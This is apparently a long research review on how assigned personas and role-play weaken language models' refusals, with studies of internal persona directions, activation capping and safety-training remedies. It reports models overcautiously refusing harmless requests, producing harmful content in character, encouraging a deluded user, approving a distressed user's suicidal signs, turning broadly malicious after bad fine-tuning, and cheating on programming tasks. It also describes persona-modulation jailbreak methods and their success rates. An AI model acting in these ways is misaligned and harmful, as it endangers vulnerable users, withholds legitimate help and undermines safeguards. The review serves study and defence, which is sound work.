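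Researchers could test the odds calculation by adding in-character text one sentence at a time. If the calculation is right, the model should keep refusing at first, and then its refusal rate should drop sharply within a few sentences. Harmless text should have the opposite effect, because it is evidence of a well-behaved speaker. Li and colleagues' harmless sample dialogues made Llama's personas safer but helped the Qwen models much less.

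Another test would be to train a model to refuse while playing certain villains, then assign it different ones. If it still refused, it would have learned a rule that applies to any role. Otherwise, it would have learned something only about the villains it was trained on.

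## What changes inside the model when it takes a role?

Researchers can't tell from replies alone whether the Assistant is playing a dictator or has been replaced by him, because a sufficiently faithful performance would use the same words. They can also examine the activations that a model computes as it writes. Companies rarely give outsiders access to these, so most of this work uses open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are usually smaller than the leading commercial systems.

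The main methods support different claims. An internal measurement that correlates with later behaviour can help predict it, but something else may cause both. Steering changes the activations directly, so it can show that pushing a model in some direction is enough to change its replies, but not that the model normally relies on that direction, since a strong push may disturb much else. Decoding translates a layer's activations into words or labels. It shows what information a researcher can recover, but the model may not use that information when it writes.

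A direction that seems to represent a behaviour can also fail further testing. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes directions that seemed to represent giving in to a user who pushes back, but failed a stricter validation that a control direction passed. The follow-up, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), found such a direction in larger models, so a result from one model may not hold in another, even for the same behaviour.

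### From 275 roles to one main axis

The most detailed study of roles is *The Assistant Axis*, by Christina Lu and colleagues. They studied three open-weight models, Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. With help from another model, they listed 275 roles, ranging from editor and jester to ghost and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. They asked the same 240 questions under every prompt, such as how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work, which produced 1,200 replies per role. They also collected 1,200 replies from each model as its default self.

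A judge model then sorted the replies into three groups: those in which the model fully took on the role, those in which it still called itself an AI but had some of the role's traits, and those in which it didn't take on the role. For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged the activations at a middle layer over all the words of the full portrayals, and did the same for the partial ones, provided the group had at least ten replies. Each average is a role vector, a list of numbers that summarises the model's internal state while it plays that role. Many roles produced two vectors, so each model ended up with between 377 and 463.

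The team used principal component analysis to find out how the vectors differ. This method finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. A small number of components accounted for most of the variation, with four covering 70% of it in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The table lists the roles at each end of the first component.

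| Model | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Bohemian, trickster, bard, prophet, romantic | Engineer, analyst, researcher, examiner, forecaster |
| Qwen 3 32B | Bohemian, wanderer, trickster, exile, actor | Evaluator, examiner, reviewer, analyst, consultant |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ghost, hermit, wraith, leviathan, bard | Interpreter, tutor, evaluator, reviewer, consultant |

Although the models come from three companies, the roles had almost the same positions along this component in each, with correlations above 0.92 between every pair of models. The later components were less similar across models.

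Lu and colleagues calculated the components from the roles alone, then added the default Assistant. On the first component, it fell at the far right of the table, only 0.03 from the end of a scale on which the two most extreme roles are 0 and 1. On each of the next nine components, it was at least 0.27 from either end. The largest difference between roles therefore seems to be how closely they resemble the Assistant.

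The method may have exaggerated this pattern. The analysis combined partial portrayals, in which the model still called itself an AI, with complete ones, so some of the variation was between replies that mention being an AI and replies that don't. But the roles in the table also clearly differ in a way unrelated to AI, with many office jobs at one end and many wanderers and spirits at the other.

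For the rest of the study, the team used a simpler measure, which they call the Assistant Axis. They subtracted the average activations of all the complete portrayals from those of the default Assistant. The resulting direction points from role-play towards the Assistant and is close to the first component in all three models (the cosine similarity at the middle layer is above 0.71). A reply's projection on the axis is a single number that measures how far its activations lie in that direction.

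### An axis older than the Assistant

Some of this structure exists before post-training. When Lu and colleagues fed the same replies to the base version of Gemma, its first component had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the finished model's. But the base model was reading text that the finished model had written, so the test shows only that a base model can represent the difference between a consultant's answer and a ghost's, not that it would produce either.

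Steering gives better evidence. The team took the axis from finished models, added it to the activations of the base versions of Gemma and Llama 3.1 70B, and had them continue openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant made the speakers more often therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and much less often people with a religious purpose. Base models have not learned to be the Assistant, so the direction must have had some other meaning in them. This supports the view of Marks and colleagues that post-training refines existing characters, but it doesn't show how much post-training adds.

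### Pushing a model towards or away from the Assistant

Without steering, the models often kept their own identity when given a job-like role. When Qwen was told to be a debugger and asked its name, it said it was Qwen. When Lu and colleagues steered it away from the Assistant, it called itself Alex Carter, a software developer with more than a decade of experience. Llama invented human and nonhuman identities about equally often, while Gemma more often invented nonhuman ones. With stronger steering, the models tended to drop the assigned job and speak in a mystical style, which seems to be characteristic of the far end of the axis.

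The most safety-relevant test used 1,100 pairings of a hostile persona with a question, taken from an earlier study of persona modulation and covering 44 kinds of harm. The three models gave harmful replies to 65.3% to 88.5% of the questions with the persona, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% without it. The judge agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 replies.

The persona accounts for less of that gap than it first appears, because some of the questions are harmful only when a particular character answers them. For example, one persona, a business owner who evades taxes, is asked how to reduce overhead costs. Without the persona, any model can answer this question harmlessly. The comparison therefore mixes two effects, because the persona weakens refusals and also turns some innocent questions into harmful requests.

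Steering towards the Assistant made harmful replies much less common, but refusals increased only slightly, and only in some models. More often, the model stayed on the subject and gave a harmless answer. A persona who supported violent environmental protest, for example, recommended boycotts and complaints to regulators. Qwen, playing the head of a trafficking ring, answered a question about finding victims with bland advice on recruiting staff, as if the prompt had contained no persona. This suggests that the axis mainly affects how far the model takes on a role, which in turn makes harmful replies rarer.

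Steering in the opposite direction raised the harmful response rate only slightly, but rates were already as high as 88.5%, which left little room for an increase.

### The angel and the demon

Lu and colleagues used two-turn conversations to test whether moving away from the Assistant is harmful in itself, which would make any distant character dangerous. In the first turn, the model received one of the 275 roles and answered one of ten harmless questions, which gave 2,750 openings. The team measured where each first reply lay on the axis. They then followed every opening with each of 440 harmful questions, or 1.21 million second turns in all, and calculated how often the answers were harmful.

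The model tended to give harmful answers more often when its first reply was further from the Assistant. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance statistically accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation between openings. The rest must come from other factors, including what the character is like. For example, the demon gave harmful answers more often than the angel, although both were about equally far from the Assistant.

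Openings close to the Assistant very rarely led to harmful answers, while distant ones led to anything from few to many. Lu and colleagues conclude that moving away from the Assistant makes it possible for the model to take on harmful traits, but whether it does depends on the character. The table of roles fits this conclusion, since the roles at the extreme are bards, hermits and ghosts, which are strange but not especially wicked. In Qwen, a separate component (the third) has caregivers and healers at one end and hackers, saboteurs and smugglers at the other. A monitor that measured only distance from the Assistant would flag harmless characters such as angels along with harmful ones such as demons.

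The correlation doesn't establish that distance causes harm. A villain's role prompt could move the activations and weaken refusals through separate processes. The steering results make a causal link more plausible, because the team changed the activations without changing the prompt. But they steered mostly hostile personas, so the results don't show whether moving an angel persona further from the Assistant would make it dangerous.

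### Drift in ordinary conversations

A model can also move away from the Assistant without being assigned a role. Lu and colleagues had three commercial models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) play users in conversations of up to 15 turns with the models being tested, which had no system prompt. The conversations covered coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI, with 100 in each area for each pairing of models.

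In coding conversations, all three models stayed close to the Assistant. They mostly did in writing conversations too, although Gemma moved away somewhat, perhaps because users asked for particular literary voices. When users discussed emotional problems or pressed the model about its own awareness, the projections fell well below those for coding, with every model and every simulated user.

How far the model drifts from the Assistant seems to depend more on the latest message than on the length of the conversation. From the content of a user's message, the team could predict 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply would lie on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it would move from the previous reply. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model near the Assistant. Messages in which users revealed distress, or demanded to know what being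 an AI feels like, moved it away.

One of the team's case studies shows that the change can be reversed. Qwen, playing a broker who sells inside information, moved far from the Assistant and answered a series of unethical questions. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, including how a hobby investor should do research. After several of these, Qwen returned to its usual range. The next harmful request was for a fake passport, and Qwen refused it in half of the repeated runs.

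Other cases were more worrying because the user hadn't asked for anything harmful. Qwen encouraged a simulated user who believed they had awakened its consciousness, even after the user said their family was worried. Llama presented itself as a distressed user's special companion and later responded approvingly to signs that the user was thinking of suicide. In both conversations, the projection fell as the replies got worse.

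These cases don't prove that a change of character was responsible. A reply about grief differs from a reply about code in subject and tone, and either difference could shift the projection without any change of character. The role vectors avoid this problem because every role answered the same questions, but the conversations covered different subjects. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated users may also have behaved differently from real people.

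The stability that Lu and colleagues observed over fifteen turns of coding, which is short by current standards, may not extend to an agent that works for hundreds of steps. *ContextEcho* (2026) found substantial persona drift in long coding sessions, though it measured replies rather than activations. The amount of drift varied widely across the 23 models it tested, which came from ten organisations.

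### Activation capping

Constantly pushing a model towards the Assistant could make it worse at other tasks. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which intervenes only when the projection falls below a set level. For the activations h at one layer, the rule is

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection on it and τ is the minimum allowed. In words, if the projection is at or above the minimum, nothing changes. If it is below, the rule adds just enough of the axis to bring it up to the minimum. Suppose the minimum is 10 and v has length 1. Activations with a projection of 12 stay as they are, while those with a projection of 6 get four units of the axis added. Everything about the activations that doesn't lie along the axis remains the same.

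Capping one layer had too little effect, so the team capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the later part of the network. They didn't report capping results for Gemma. The minimum that worked best was close to the average projection of the Assistant's replies.

With these settings, capping reduced harmful replies to the hostile personas by nearly 60%. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, reports a reduction of roughly 50% in its public summary. The models did about as well as before on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and slightly better on some.

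Even a 60% reduction would leave the rates of harmful replies in the earlier test at 26% to 35%, compared with less than 5% when the models had no persona. The team also chose the layers and the minimum by comparing results on these same tests, so the benefit could be smaller with new prompts. None of the four capability tests measured role-play, the ability that capping is most likely to damage. In the corrupt broker example, Qwen still accepted the role under capping but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

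Lu and colleagues also replayed the conversations about delusions and suicide with capping. Qwen became more measured about its own consciousness, and Llama recognised the user's distress and encouraged contact with other people. These are a few selected examples, but they give better evidence of cause than the correlations do. Because the user's messages were identical in both versions, the change in the activations must have caused the difference in the replies.

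### How much of the Assistant stays in the role

Distance along an axis can't distinguish between an actor who has moved away from the Assistant and a character who has replaced it. To address this, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into smaller parts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction is called a feature, and many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as dogs or a formal tone.

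The team studied Gemma-3-4B, a small model, when it answered as the Assistant, when it spoke as one of four assigned personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and when it wrote a story about a character. To find out what a feature does, they strengthened and weakened it and had another model describe how the replies changed.

A model seems to keep more of the Assistant's internal state when it speaks as a character than when it writes a story about one. One feature that makes the model comfort the user and validate their feelings was active in at least 99.5% of replies from the Assistant and from every persona, including the dog. An early feature linked to being an artificial system was active in 47% to 98.9% of the personas' replies. Apart from that early feature, the features tied to the Assistant's traits and identity were active in at most 2.2% of story samples.

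The personas also showed what Danilov and colleagues call "Immersive Simulation Mode", which the Assistant usually lacked. The team links this mode mainly to two features, one of which was active in 4.3% of the Assistant's replies, 45% of the teacher's and nearly all of the other personas'. When the team suppressed both features, the replies read like the Assistant trying to play a character instead of the character speaking.

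The same mode sometimes appeared when the model had no role. The feature was active in 23% of the Assistant's replies to users who expressed stress and 16.2% of its replies to angry users, and the replies could become oddly theatrical. This agrees with the drift that Lu and colleagues found in emotional conversations, although Gemma entered the mode immediately, while Llama-3.1-8B moved into it over several turns.

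For these four personas, the Assistant seems to be playing the part. This also fits the idea that the Assistant's traits carry over into other characters. But playing a kind janitor gives the model no reason to abandon the Assistant's values, and the team didn't send any of the personas harmful requests. The same analysis of a dictator or a fraudster would be more informative, particularly if it identified which of the Assistant's features disappear when the model stops refusing.

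### When the persona belongs to the user

A model's representation of the user can also affect whether it refuses a request. In *Who's asking?*, Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues at Google tested this in Llama 2 13B chat, a model from 2023. Llama refused a standard set of harmful requests, so they had another model reword them to be less blatant. Llama then answered 39% of a sample of 100 reworded requests.

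One way the researchers changed the user's persona was to add statements in which users described themselves. Most of the antisocial descriptions made the model refuse more often, but only one favourable description, "curious", made it significantly more likely to answer. The researchers suspect that the model gives little weight to users' praise of themselves.

The other was activation steering, which had larger effects. Steering the model away from its representation of a selfish user led it to answer 52% of the requests. Steering it directly away from refusal had a much smaller effect, raising the response rate by only 7.7% from its starting level. The steering mostly didn't change replies to harmless requests, so it didn't simply make the model agree to everything.

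Part of the explanation may be that the model reads the same request more charitably. The researchers inserted activations from a steered run into a new prompt that asked the model to describe the user's motives. When the steering subtracted selfishness, the model tended to describe innocent motives, such as wanting to write a fictional study when the request was for misinformation. As with other decoding methods, the description may not match whatever led the model to answer the original request, because the model produced it in response to a new prompt.

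Other jailbreaks may work differently. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) cites research in which some jailbreaks weakened refusal without reversing the model's internal judgement that a request was harmful. A model could therefore answer because it no longer recognises the harm, or because it recognises the harm but fails to refuse. Better recognition of harm would address only the first problem.

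Ghandeharioun and colleagues also investigated where refusal arises in the network. To generate the first word of the reply, they sent the model's state at an intermediate layer straight to the output, skipping the later layers. The requests that the model answered varied with the layer they used. They conclude that safety training creates safeguards in particular layers and doesn't remove harmful knowledge throughout the model.

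The experiment suggests that the later layers help decide whether a reply begins as a refusal, but not that a finished harmful answer already exists halfway through the network. The shortcut applied only to the first word, and the complete network wrote the rest. The best single layer produced a response rate of 40%, barely above the ordinary 39%. The rate reached 55% only when a request counted as answered if any of the layers tried had worked, which gave the model many more chances.

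The measure of success was also generous, since a reply counted if it began to answer or showed willingness to. Human raters agreed only moderately about which replies qualified (0.415 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Early tests on Gemma 7B suggested similar results, but most of the results come from one old model.

### A "toxic persona" in GPT-4o

Most of this research relies on open-weight models. The main exception comes from OpenAI, which can examine its own models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) investigated why a model trained on insecure code begins to express malice in unrelated conversations. They trained copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance, and these copies also began to express malice in unrelated conversations. One copy trained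 only on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

The team trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations as it processed pre-training text and got 2.1 million features. To find out what had changed, they compared the features' activity before and after the bad training and picked the 1,000 that had increased most. They then steered the original model with each one and kept the ten that controlled malicious behaviour most strongly.

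The strongest of these ten features was most active on pre-training passages in which morally questionable characters speak, so the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o write like a comically evil character, and suppressing it in the badly trained copies made their output less malicious. Several of the other nine features involved sarcasm or satire, including sarcastic bad advice.

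Wang and colleagues propose, in agreement with Marks and colleagues, that training on bad advice strengthens malicious or sarcastic characters that GPT-4o had already learned to represent in pre-training. Wang's team saw similar behaviour in o3-mini, a reasoning model. After training that rewarded wrong answers, it sometimes mentioned other personas in its written reasoning, including a "bad boy".

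The change in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the malicious copies from the well-behaved ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team had picked the feature partly for how much it increased in malicious copies. Better evidence is that the feature also became more active in models that scored 0% on the test for malicious behaviour. This happened when only 5% of the training examples were bad, whereas the score rose above zero only at around 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. It also happened in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks.

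The team point out that their case was easy because they already knew what bad behaviour to look for, could produce it reliably and were comparing models before and after a short period of training. The feature doesn't explain everything. Strengthening it made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it less accurate, whereas strengthening one of the sarcasm features did reduce its accuracy.

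*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides stronger causal evidence, though only for one model of one size. The researchers identified a small set of persona-related directions that existed before the bad training. Keeping those directions out of the activations during training prevented the model from becoming broadly malicious. Adding them to the original model made it broadly malicious, and larger amounts had a stronger effect. The researchers haven't established whether the directions come from pre-training or from an earlier stage of post-training.

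These findings concern models whose parameters have changed, whereas a system prompt leaves the parameters alone. However, the toxic persona feature was also strongly active when GPT-4o processed jailbreaks that told it to adopt a persona. Telling a model to play a villain may therefore activate some of the same internal mechanisms as training it on bad advice. To test this, OpenAI could suppress the feature while GPT-4o plays a villain and measure whether it starts refusing again. If it kept answering, the feature would be a sign that the model had taken on a villain's role, but not the reason it had stopped refusing.

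## How well does persona assignment work as a deliberate attack, and what reduces it?

Someone who wants a harmful answer can assign a persona on purpose, a practice called persona modulation. The best-known measurement is an old one from 2023, when Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues reported in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* that hostile personas raised GPT-4's harmful response rate from 0.23% to 42.5%. They describe this as a 185-fold increase, but that ratio is much less reliable than the 42.5% figure.

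### Two replies out of 860

Without a persona, GPT-4 answered 43 requests 20 times each, and two of the 860 replies (0.23%) were harmful. With one harmful reply, the ratio of 42.5% to the no-persona rate would have been about 365, and with three, about 120. A standard 95% interval for two cases in 860 runs from roughly 0.03% to 0.84%, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 50 to 1,500. Even that range is too narrow, because 20 replies to the same request aren't independent. The 42.5% rate is based on 1,935 replies and is far more stable.

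The judge also made mistakes. It was GPT-4 with a short instruction, known as PICT, to say whether a text contained a given kind of harmful content. Shah and colleagues labelled 300 replies by hand and found that 91% of the replies the judge flagged were harmful, but that it missed about a third of the harmful ones. They therefore call their result a lower bound. If the judge made errors at the same rates on all the persona replies, around 60% of them were actually harmful.

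Many of the requests were innocuous, and a model with no persona can answer them harmlessly, so refusals aren't the main reason for the low baseline. One request asked about the roles of men and women in society, and the one meant to test advocacy of genocide asked for thoughts on population control. As in Lu and colleagues' tests, weaker refusals therefore explain only part of the increase.

The results also varied widely by subject. Averaged over GPT-4, Claude 2 and the open model Vicuna, the rate was 96% for promoting xenophobia and 81% for promoting sexism, but 23% for hacking, 18% for identity theft and 10% for malware. It was 62% for general advice on illegal activities, but GPT-4's printed example in that category only mentions manipulation, disinformation and blackmail in general terms and warns that they are unethical. So the 42.5% measures toxic opinion more than harmful assistance.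 The team got detailed help with serious crimes when a person refined the attack by hand, but they present those replies as examples and give no rate.

### Harmful replies that help nobody

A reply can break a developer's rules and still be useless to a criminal. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a judge to measure that difference. It asks whether the model refused, and rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

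score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A reply rated 2 for specificity and 4 for convincingness gets (0.25 + 0.75)/2 = 0.5. One that agrees to help with a fraud but offers only platitudes gets close to zero, the same as a refusal.

Five people rated 1,361 replies for comparison. On a scale from 0 to 1, PICT's scores averaged 0.23 above the human ratings, and StrongREJECT's averaged 0.01 above. PICT's ranking of attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo also had a correlation of only 0.10 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT's.

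One check found that PICT misses harm, and the other found that it exaggerates harm. These findings are compatible because the human raters were answering different questions. A sinister speech about power, for example, may well contain harmful content but offer very little practical help. Shah and colleagues' figure is therefore probably too low as a measure of harmful content and too high as a measure of practical help.

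Souly and colleagues also found that the attacks that best overcame refusals tended to make a model's answers worse. This is less reassuring now than it was in 2024. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost a third of its accuracy on science questions when attacked, but the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7%. Role-play attacks caused single-digit losses in every model except Haiku.

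More recent work confirms that an attack's measured success depends heavily on the judge. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six judging methods that used the same underlying model, and their agreement with people still differed substantially. StrongREJECT was among the best. In an extreme case from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), one type of attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but in 4 of 150 under StrongREJECT's criteria. Many of the "successful" replies just restated the request.

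The number of attempts also matters, as it did in Liu and colleagues' tests. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 90 attempts have a 60% chance of at least one success. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times each, with no persona or other disguise, and half of the requests succeeded at least once under the stricter judge. The judge had 100 chances to make a mistake on each request, so some of those successes may be false.

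### Current frontier models

Developers' own reports from 2026 describe models that are harder to attack, though not specifically with personas. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's safety overview also describes Astra as more robust over longer sequences of steps, based on offline tests and adversarial testing by people inside and outside the company. The 91.5% figure covers a set of attacks on cybersecurity alone, so a model could do well on that test and still insult people when assigned the persona of a dictator.

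In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was more robust to misuse than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts. The second finding is more relevant here because personas usually go in the system prompt. In September Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 complied more often than other recent Claude models with system prompt instructions to assert things it knew to be false. Neither finding about system prompts separates assigned personas from other kinds of instruction.

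None of these results measures how often role-play produces harmful responses. The closest independent figures come from open models, such as the average of 29% that Li and colleagues measured across 24 personas in Qwen3.5-27B. That average can't be assumed to hold for Claude or GPT-6, which were trained differently and run behind additional safeguards.

### Training a safe character into the model

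If post-training selects a character, as Marks and colleagues argue, developers could choose that character deliberately. Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Beyond Refusal Patterns* by having a large model, Qwen3-Max, write a profile of a fictional person who is honest, kind and competent at almost everything. In character, Qwen3-Max then answered about 600 questions from two personality tests and the World Values Survey, and refused 240 harmful requests, giving the character's own reasons. One refusal appeals to human dignity as well as labour law.

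A model trained on these answers might learn only how this person fills in questionnaires, so the team also turned the questions into everyday situations, such as meeting the neighbours after moving house. They then trained six small models on the questions and answers without the profile, so that the models had to learn the character in their parameters. They trained a control version of each model on the same amount of text, made up of ordinary conversations and generic refusals of the same 240 requests.

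The table compares the two kinds of training. In the "forced opening" test, the researchers wrote the first words of each reply themselves, as though the model had already agreed to help.

| Model | Harmful replies, control | Harmful replies, safe role | Forced opening, control | Forced opening, safe role | Harmless requests fully answered, control | Harmless requests fully answered, safe role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
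| Gemma2-2B | 8% | 2% | 65% | 23% | 24% | 42% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 15% | 9% | 43% | 17% | 30% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14% | 14% | 41% | 20% | 24% | 36% |
| LRC-4B | 22% | 19% | 13% | 5% | 50% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 21% | 22% | 17% | 29% | 26% | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1% | 4% | 7% | 2% | 57% | 66% |

The safe role helped most with forced openings, where it at least halved the harmful replies of all four base models. The last two models in the table, which had already been trained as assistants, gained little. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the safe role did worse than the control when the opening was forced. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct it did better than the control, but the model's harmful reply rate was only 2% before any of this training, so the safe role mostly avoided making the model worse.

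The most relevant test for assigned personas used a set of attack templates that includes role-play. Compared with the control, training in the safe role cut Llama's harmful replies from 30% to 14% and LRC-4B's from 60% to 48%. Qwen2.5-3B's rate stayed at about 27%, so this training evidently doesn't always protect a model against instructions to adopt another persona.

Putting the profile in the system prompt lowered LRC-4B's average rate only from 37% to 33%, whereas training on the character's answers lowered it to 19%. Anthropic also reports that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved Claude Opus 5's handling of harmful requests. Such instructions are easy to add, but anyone who writes their own system prompt can leave them out.

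The main drawback was unnecessary refusals. The harmless requests in the table contain alarming words, and models with the safe role fully answered only 36% to 66% of them. That was higher than the control in five of the six models, although the original models complied more often than either. When the team left out the everyday situations, Gemma's harmful replies fell to 0.7%, but much of this apparent safety came from refusing nearly everything, since it fully answered fewer than 10% of the harmless requests.

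Pang and colleagues didn't test fiction. Their character is supposed never to offend anyone, so it is poorly suited to writing a murderer's monologue. In Jun and colleagues' study, preference training made OLMo-3.1-32B much worse at portraying immoral characters. A fair test would ask the trained model for both a convincing villain and real help with a crime, and score the two separately.

### When developers train a model to play characters

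Companies that sell role-play products often train their models on characters' dialogue, and this can make the models less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the character is admirable. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 95 versions of Llama-3-8B, each to play a different character. The average refusal rate on a standard set of 520 harmful requests fell from 98% to 75%.

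In a closer test of ten characters with three sets of harmful requests, the original model refused 95.1% of requests on average. The refusal rate fell to 83.3% with light training, which adds a small number of new parameters and leaves the existing ones unchanged, and to 73.0% with training that changed every parameter.

How often the models refused harmful requests depended heavily on the character. The model trained as Freddy Krueger, the killer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused 23.5% of them, the one trained as Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast* refused 44.7%, and the one trained as Stephen Hawking refused 88.9%. Some of the drop in refusals for the Hawking model probably came from the additional training itself rather than his character, since earlier research had shown that further training on harmless text can also weaken refusals. Zhao and colleagues can't say how much, because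 they had no control model trained on the same amount of text without a character.

Their judge checked only whether the model explicitly refused, which makes some failures look worse than they are. When asked about making ammunition, the Hawking model gave general remarks about suitable materials, whereas the original model had refused. StrongREJECT would probably give that reply a low score.

Training a model to play one character also made it easier to attack by assigning it another. The original Llama refused every request in a test that told it to be an amoral Machiavellian adviser. The average refusal rate on that test fell to 53% after full training on the ten characters and to 93% after light training.

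The proposed remedy, called SaRFT, looks for the parts of a character's dialogue that put refusals at risk. For each training reply y to a prompt x, it computes two scores,

s_role = log[π_role(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

s_unsafe = log[π_unsafe(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

Here π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives to the reply without a system prompt, π_role is the probability when the model is told to be the character, and π_unsafe is the probability when the character is also told to ignore moral and legal limits. A reply counts as risky if s_unsafe is larger than s_role. Because π_ref appears in both scores, it cancels out, so a reply is risky if dropping the character's limits makes it more likely, even if its probability only rises from 0.02 to 0.03.

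SaRFT doesn't delete the risky replies. The model still learns from them, but training minimises

L = L_CE + λL_KL,

where L_CE rewards imitation of the character and L_KL penalises the model for moving away from its original predictions on the risky replies. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. About 41% of Gaston's dialogue counted as risky, compared with 20% of Hawking's, so villains get the tightest restraint.

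With light training, SaRFT brought the average refusal rate back up from 83.3% to 93.5%. Ordinary training had raised the role-play score from 21.5 to 27.6, and SaRFT kept about four-fifths of that improvement, scoring 26.4. With full training, SaRFT brought refusals back up from 73.0% to 87.1% without lowering the role-play score. On the Machiavellian test, however, the fully trained models' refusals recovered only to 73%.

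However, that score is of little use for judging fiction because it measures how many words a reply shares with a reference answer. A model playing Gaston could score well by knowing the plot, even if it no longer made him menacing. Developers would also have to choose a suitable λ for each character, as the researchers did, which is awkward for a product whose users invent their own characters.

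As the model writes, a rival method called ROSE suppresses words that a harmful system prompt would make more likely. This is close to the reverse of the technique that Jun and colleagues used to make villains more convincing. ROSE restored the fully trained models' refusal rate to 94.5%, but the models lost more than half of their gain in role-play.

### Classifiers outside the model

All of these methods rely on the model playing the persona to refuse. A classifier is a separate system that checks requests or replies, and the persona instruction doesn't change its parameters or task. Liu and colleagues applied the same principle when they used a second model as an editor. Activation capping instead acts on the internal state of the model playing the persona.

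Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has classifiers that flag requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (copying a model by training another on its answers). According to the announcement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, when a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead and the user is told. OpenAI also combines refusals with classifiers, some of which read the model's activations, and looks for misuse after the fact.

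In tests of Anthropic's biology classifier, most known attacks almost never got through, but Zhu and colleagues found that the strongest evaded it at least 92% of the time. These classifiers also do nothing about most of the toxic speech that persona experiments have measured. For example, a persona that abuses immigrants or praises a massacre falls outside all three areas that Fable 5's classifiers cover.

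Because the classifiers are narrow, a novelist can write a racist character or a domestic murder without triggering one for pathogens. Thrillers about epidemics or hackers are less protected. The blogger thezvi complains in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "(sometimes comically) broad range of biological questions" sends users to the older model. A novelist writing about a plague would probably have the same problem, though a weaker model's answer would be more useful to them than a refusal.

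### What developers' rules allow

Anthropic and OpenAI publish rules on what a persona may change. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, lets businesses give Claude a different name and personality, but Claude is supposed to keep its own values, like an actor playing a part. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's rules above instructions from developers who build on its models, and developers' instructions above users'. A persona in a developer's system prompt therefore can't authorise something that OpenAI prohibits.

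In principle, rules like these restrict fiction very little. A model that followed them exactly would write a poisoner's threats and leave out the recipe for the poison. But the models that Yi and colleagues tested were unconvincing villains even in scenes that needed no dangerous content, so training seems to have made them more cautious than the rules require.

The rules affect behaviour only as far as training makes the model follow them. Most personas are assigned in the system prompt, and Claude Sonnet 5 became slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts even though it improved on Anthropic's measure of adherence to the constitution.

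## Does the effect last in long conversations, and does it appear in real products?

Most persona experiments give a model a character, send it one request and score the reply. Users of role-play and companion products may talk to the same character for weeks, through an app that adds its own training, instructions and filters. In long, harmless conversations, a persona's effect on refusals tends to fade, but companion products still give many harmful replies to vulnerable users, often through characters meant to be kind.

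### A hundred rounds in character

*Persistent Personas?* tested seven models (two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash) in conversations of 102 rounds. The researchers assigned eight fictional personas, including Gaston, the vampire Lestat, the murderous computer HAL 9000 and Michael Scott, the clueless manager from *The Office*. They used the system prompt to instruct the model to stay in character and never reveal that it was an AI. They also ran the same conversations on each model without a persona.

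Half of the conversations were interviews where the user asked about the persona's childhood, career and hopes. In the other half, the user made ordinary requests taken from real chatbot users, such as a recipe for shortbread or a plan for four days in Lyon. Both kinds were longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of chatbot logs.

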